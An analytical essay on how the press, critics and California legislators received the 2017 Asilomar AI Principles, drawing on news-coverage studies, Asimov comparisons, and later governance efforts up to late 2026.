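Many computer scientists complain in private that press coverage of AI is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", according to a Reuters Institute article that itself described the coverage as generally positive. Researchers also differ in how they read Garvey and Maskal's 2020 sentiment analysis, which is often cited on this question. Some cite it as evidence that AI news was mostly optimistic. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites it as evidence that stories still promoted the technology but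 increasingly mentioned inequality, surveillance and bias.

Newer studies count the two fears separately. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks from AI, about 25.3% covered economic risks and 7.24% existential ones. The economic category includes unstable financial markets as well as lost jobs, and the model often disagreed with human coders about categories, so the figures are rough. But the gap is more than three to one, so it would probably remain if the articles were sorted more accurately.

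The same three researchers found a political difference in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In US outlets, 37.3% of articles on AI's negative effects covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, and 20.0% covered safety failures and limitations. In the safety category, left-leaning outlets wrote about systems that work badly, such as chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control.

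Economic harm has had more coverage than existential risk in recent years, but the reverse was true in the small sample of Asilomar reports. Gizmodo, ScienceAlert, Inverse, Techvibes and Rappler all evoked an apocalypse, and Rappler opened with how to stop AI going rogue "like Skynet". Only Wired led with jobs. The comparison is loose because the newer studies classified whole articles, while the classification of the Asilomar reports relies heavily on headlines.

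Some of the negative tone may have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative in tone, against 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere. But the figure for North American articles on other subjects was even higher, at 40.8%. North American stories about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those elsewhere, though this gap shrank to 5.0 points after controlling for tone. The articles date from 2022 to 2024, so they can't show why editors chose those headlines in 2017, but they suggest that a grim headline in the American press is weak evidence of any special fear of AI.

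### Whether one fear crowds out the other

Weld shared Etzioni's complaint about where attention was going. He signed the principles but told FLI that he had been "a little bit torn" because the list didn't show which ones mattered most. He agreed with principle 21, on catastrophic risks ("How could I disagree?"), but it made him uneasy because he thought it implied a significant chance of an existential disaster and would distract people from problems such as employment. He was "much more worried about job loss" than about Skynet.

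FLI quoted that remark under principle 19 in its post on the drafting, but left out Weld's comment that "a number of people at the workshop" thought superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Reporters who relied on the post rather than the full interview could not have known how common Weld thought the view was. Weld also felt that the conference had discussed nearer-term risks too little, but Wired gave a different impression.

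He argued that the immediate risk depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power people give it, a position that fits neither headline. An automated trading system lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, though it was far less intelligent than DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which couldn't hurt anyone. He also applauded research on human-level AI and wanted some people to work on it.

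Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the other side in the same FLI post. He argued that AI researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become as capable as it can be. If they turn out to be wrong, he said, they will have lost nothing. This argument works only if preparing takes little away from other work, and Weld's objection was that time and concern spent on superintelligence are not available for anything else.

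Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risks reduce concern about immediate harms, which include job losses. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Those who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms did not consistently drop. All groups thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones. In the second experiment, the existential headlines seemed to lower the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger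 third experiment.

These results suggest that apocalypse headlines probably didn't make readers care less about jobs. They don't address Weld and Etzioni's concern, which was how researchers and institutions spend their effort. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the wider argument into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and the second is that those effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper disputes both. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the investment may have prompted the talk of existential risk. More money for AI also doesn't have to mean less attention to its harms.

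The dispute was still unresolved in September 2026. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

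## The principles reported as a code of ethics

Four of the sixteen reports presented the principles as a set of rules. The Irish Times used the phrase "new AI code" in its headline, but the article called the document a list. The article also described the controls on self-improving AI as a "stipulation", a word used for the terms of a contract. The Indian Express column by Mohan, a foreign-policy analyst, went much further, using the word "code" ten times and saying that the code "insists", "urges" and "declares".

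The principles are worded more mildly than this coverage suggests. Nineteen of the 23 use "should" and only three use "must" (principles 13 on personal data and liberty, 21 on catastrophic risks and 22 on self-improving AI). Mohan wrote that the code "insists", but the quoted wording was "it should be possible to ascertain why".

Futurism promised a "Law of Robotics" in its headline, and its subheading said that the principles "will govern our AI". It first listed four "key points", all of them questions copied from principle 2, which suggests topics for research funding. One of them is what values AI should have, and a law that left this undecided couldn't govern very much.

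### Asimov's three laws

Futurism's headline alludes to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. New Atlas named him in its own headline, "Move over Asimov", and wrote that the list "reads like an extended version" of his Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov set these out in a 1942 short story, *Runaround*:

1. A robot must not harm a human, or let a human come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey humans, unless this would break the first law.
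3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this would break the first or second law.

Comparing the principles to Asimov's laws is misleading mainly because his laws are orders to robots, while none of the 23 principles gives an order to a machine. Most address the people who build, fund or use AI. Principle 2 is for funders, principle 5 for rival development teams and principle 9 for designers. Principle 10, that highly autonomous systems should be designed to have goals that match human values, comes closest to Asimov's laws, but the duty still falls on the designer.

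Mohan wrote that, according to the code, AI "should not be allowed to subvert human societies". Principle 17 is actually about "the power conferred by control of highly advanced AI systems", so it is a warning to whoever controls the AI. A company that used an obedient system to manipulate an election would violate it. Readers who miss this distinction may blame the system instead of the company.

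Asimov also ranked his laws so that a robot would know which to follow when two conflicted, though this doesn't always work. In *Runaround*, a robot runs in circles because the second and third laws pull it in opposite directions. The Asilomar principles are not ranked. They include transparency among researchers (principle 4) and strict controls on self-improving AI (principle 22), so a laboratory that discovered how to build such a system would have to decide for itself whether to publish.

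Cuthbertson explained the ranking in Newsweek, but overstated the importance of Asimov's three laws, a plot device, by calling them a long-standing "cornerstone" of ethical robot development. Gizmodo handled Asimov best. Its article opened by saying that people might one day have to program laws into robots, but that they first needed rules for developing AI responsibly.

### "Aspirational goals"

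The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged that the principles were "by no means comprehensive", and its spokesperson told Newsweek that they were "open to differing interpretations". FLI hoped they would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals", a sentence that Rappler also printed. It opened a discussion page and invited readers to disagree politely. Anthony Aguirre told Gizmodo that the vagueness of principle 1, on beneficial intelligence, was a strength at this early stage. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he said, whereas people who draft codes usually want to limit interpretation.

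The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since become less modest about the principles, and now calls them "one of the most influential sets of governance principles". It also seems to have rewritten its post on the drafting, because the current version lacks the passages that Rappler quoted from FLI's website, including the one about aspirational goals.

Several reports told readers that nobody would enforce the list. Rappler wrote that no governing body backed it, but that it could be a starting point for laws. Mohan expected lawyers to object that the guidelines were "not enforceable", and found them "much too idealistic and vague", but still thought them a significant reflection on the challenges of AI. Gizmodo, which had called the list a "best practices rulebook", wrote that developers could violate it and "face no consequences". It also said that the list made no provision for updates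 and didn't call for institutional or government oversight. This is nearly right, although principle 8 provides for audits of AI in the courts.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates ethics, which concerns what people should do, from governance, which concerns what someone will enforce. The Asilomar list is ethics by this definition. Even "voluntary code" is a little strong if it means rules that people say they will follow. Blue and Hogan call the principles a voluntary commitment by the signatories, but the Future of Life Institute asks people to sign to "demonstrate your support", and someone can support a principle without promising to act on it.

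### Lin's landmines

Patrick Lin, the philosopher Gizmodo interviewed, made the best argument for taking the list seriously as a code. He said that people underestimate norms and so call for the "fangs of law", such as heavy fines for companies that hide security faults in an AI, even though norms shape behaviour at home, in classrooms and between countries without any legal penalty. His example was the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined, but Lin said it complied anyway because global condemnation and its political and economic consequences were enough of a deterrent "(so far)". He thought it sensible to set norms for AI early, before a market driven mostly by efficiency and profit shaped the technology.

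"So far" was a wise addition, since the United States agreed in November 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The landmine example is also an imperfect parallel, because the norm against landmines rests on a treaty that bans a particular object and binds the countries that joined it. If a country lays mines, other governments can usually find out and object. It would be much harder to show that a laboratory had failed to foster the "cooperation, trust, and transparency" in principle 4.

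Gizmodo raised a different objection, that a company such as Facebook or Google might develop a superintelligent AI that threatened humanity but earned unprecedented profits, and might not care about condemnation while making so much money. Lin's deterrent works by penalizing those who break the norm, so it is weakest when breaking the norm is most profitable.

Recent events mostly support Gizmodo. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for FLI's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. FLI campaigns for regulation, so it isn't a neutral judge, but those commitments were far more specific than anything in the Asilomar list. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows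 for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many industry leaders now think a slowdown may be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. A company may therefore sincerely accept the norm and still break it because it expects its rivals to.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the history of nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls that voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors". That probably overstates the case, since Lin claimed only that norms have some effect. But the principles most need to restrain the companies that stand to gain the most from advanced AI.

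### Hibbard refuses to sign

A norm can deter a company only if outsiders can see when the company breaks it. Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety, raised a similar concern about the principles. He had attended FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, but FLI had not invited him to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, published on 1 February, Hibbard (2017) called the two principles on transparency helpful but "much too narrow". Principle 7 covers only cases of harm, and principle 8 covers only the courts. Hibbard wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems.

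Hibbard argued that many of the effects of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice. People who don't notice a harm won't ask for the explanation that principle 7 promises. His main worry was persuasion. Free internet services already earned their money by showing people paid messages, some of them political, and an AI that was someone's constant companion could do this far more effectively. He pointed out that principle 12 gives people control of the data they generate but not of how others use it. Principle 18 opposes an arms race in weapons, the subject of a 2015 FLI letter he had signed, but the list doesn't mention races for economic or political power.

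Hibbard also thought the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably, since people disagree about what counts as human values or a healthy society. He cited Volkswagen as a reason not to trust those elites, because it had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software.

Hibbard expected two objections to openness. The first was that developers would lose their competitive advantage, which he thought acceptable given the stakes. The second was that criminals or hostile states would learn to build dangerous AI. He replied that they would still need large amounts of data, and that governments could detect their systems by the electricity, processors and bandwidth they used. This answer was weaker because it relied on a remark by Andrew Ng of Baidu that better algorithms give a competitor a lead of only about a year, and a year could matter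 a great deal if the technology were as dangerous as Hibbard feared.

He refused to sign because signing would mean accepting the omission. The text confirms his objection, since the only other mention of transparency is in principle 4, where it applies to researchers and developers but not the public.

### "Motherhood and Apple Pie"

The Guardian published a critique by Stilgoe and Maynard on the same day. They agreed with much of what the principles said, calling it "good stuff" that AI should be for the people, secure and developed for the common good. But they found it "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", too agreeable to commit anyone to much. They also thought the list was weak on accountability, because it described good AI without establishing who would be responsible if AI turned out badly.

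Stilgoe and Maynard's larger complaint was that the public had no part in the discussion. They compared the conference with the 1975 meeting on genetics, where experts had also worked out among themselves how to handle a technology that would affect everyone. They accepted the principles as a start and wanted people outside the field to test them in open, democratic debate, which they expected to be messy, as their headline said.

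Principle 3 calls for exchange between researchers and policy-makers, and principle 5 for cooperation between development teams, but none of the principles calls for consulting the public. Readers could comment on the Future of Life Institute's discussion page only after the list was finished.

The history of the 1975 model also supports them. Blue and Hogan describe a meeting 25 years later where the participants, including many of the original organisers, concluded that the model no longer worked. Disputes over genetically modified food in the 1990s had shown that scientists' assurances about containment didn't settle people's worries, and commercial interests had compromised scientists' claim to regulate themselves. Paul Berg, who had led the effort in the 1970s, wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions had to act early, because it would be too late once corporate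 scientists dominated a field. Researchers from Google and Facebook were among the most prominent people at Asilomar in 2017.

Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they argue that the process served to entrench the industry's control of AI. They write that much of the conference was about topics such as "ways to circumvent regulation", but the session on law they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

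Starting with experts also had some merit, since public consultation takes time and might have produced an even blander text. Gizmodo called the principles "imperfect and idealistic" but said people were "better off having them".

### California's two resolutions

The list came closest to official status in California. In 2018, State Assembly member Kevin Kiley proposed a resolution supporting it. The Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this "historic" and said California had "adopted legislation", but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

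The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all 23 principles and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. It gives a duty to no one except the Assembly's chief clerk, who must send out copies.

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a second resolution on the principles. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) called it "virtually identical" to the first and found the principles as relevant as they had been in 2017. No organisation, FLI included, registered support or opposition. The Assembly approved the resolution by 74 votes to none on 14 August. Nine days later the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, where it stopped. The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) lists its status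 as "Failed". The policy database AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) wrongly lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, which was probably the end of the legislative session.

The record doesn't show why the Senate dropped a measure that nobody had opposed. Legislators may no longer have needed it. On the day the resolution went to the Judiciary Committee, the state officially filed the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023). That resolution backed the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and committed the legislature to examining and implementing the blueprint's principles.

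The 2023 documents also contain two misreadings similar to those in the press coverage. The resolution says that 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia" had signed. These add up to 5,720, the total on FLI's signature page, so the "leaders" were everyone else who had signed. The committee's analysis says that the measure does not specifically address the existential threat from AI, although principle 21, which the analysis reprints, names "existential risks". The committee seems to have overlooked the part FLI cared about most because it read the list as a code of ethics.

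### How the list has aged

The principles have probably had more influence as a model for other lists than as rules. Blue and Hogan, who consider them harmful, still credit them with setting the agenda for later frameworks. *Responsible AI* (2026) reports over 160 sets of ethical principles for AI and describes a persistent gap between principles and practice, because organisations need concrete instructions and the principles remain abstract. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes the same criticism of several lists, including Asilomar's, but calls such self-regulation laudable and a possible inspiration for lawmakers. Its notes date from 2018, so it is better evidence of early opinion than of the current view.

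The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its home page that it is "best known" for the Asilomar principles. Their signature page still showed 5,720 signatures after September 2025, the same total as in June 2023, so either people have stopped signing or FLI has stopped counting. Next to that total, FLI listed higher ones for two documents that asked for something specific. Its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems had 31,810 signatures, and its 2025 statement against developing superintelligence had 106,385.

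Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, an online collection of charts about AI, gives the harshest recent verdict, scoring the principles "23 → 0 Principles, kept". Below the figure, it claims only that most of the principles "now conflict with prevailing practice", which is weaker and more plausible. It is hard to see, for example, how the industry could have broken principle 19, which cautions against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities.

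FLI has since published a tougher text. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, announced the declaration in March 2026, with backing from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. *Pro human ai declaration fli* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, describes the 2017 list as "more optimistic" and reports that FLI deliberately kept the AI industry out this time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats principle 16 almost word for word, saying that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but it introduces the sentence with "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" and has a section on AI companies' responsibility and accountability. Nine years earlier, Stilgoe and Maynard had asked for more accountability and for more people in the discussion.

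In August 2026, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that the European Commission had been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, a company that ignored the Asilomar principle on safety would risk only its reputation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI governance systems on six dimensions. It rates the voluntary commitments of leading AI laboratories "failing" on four and "strained" on two, and the EU's AI Act "adequate" on three and "strained" on three.

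On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published another list, of ten principles for responsible AI, at a gathering hosted by King Charles III. The principles came out of confidential discussions between technology companies, government and academia. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar list, called them an "important initiative". The headline of ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) mentioned the king first and ended with the words "existential risks".
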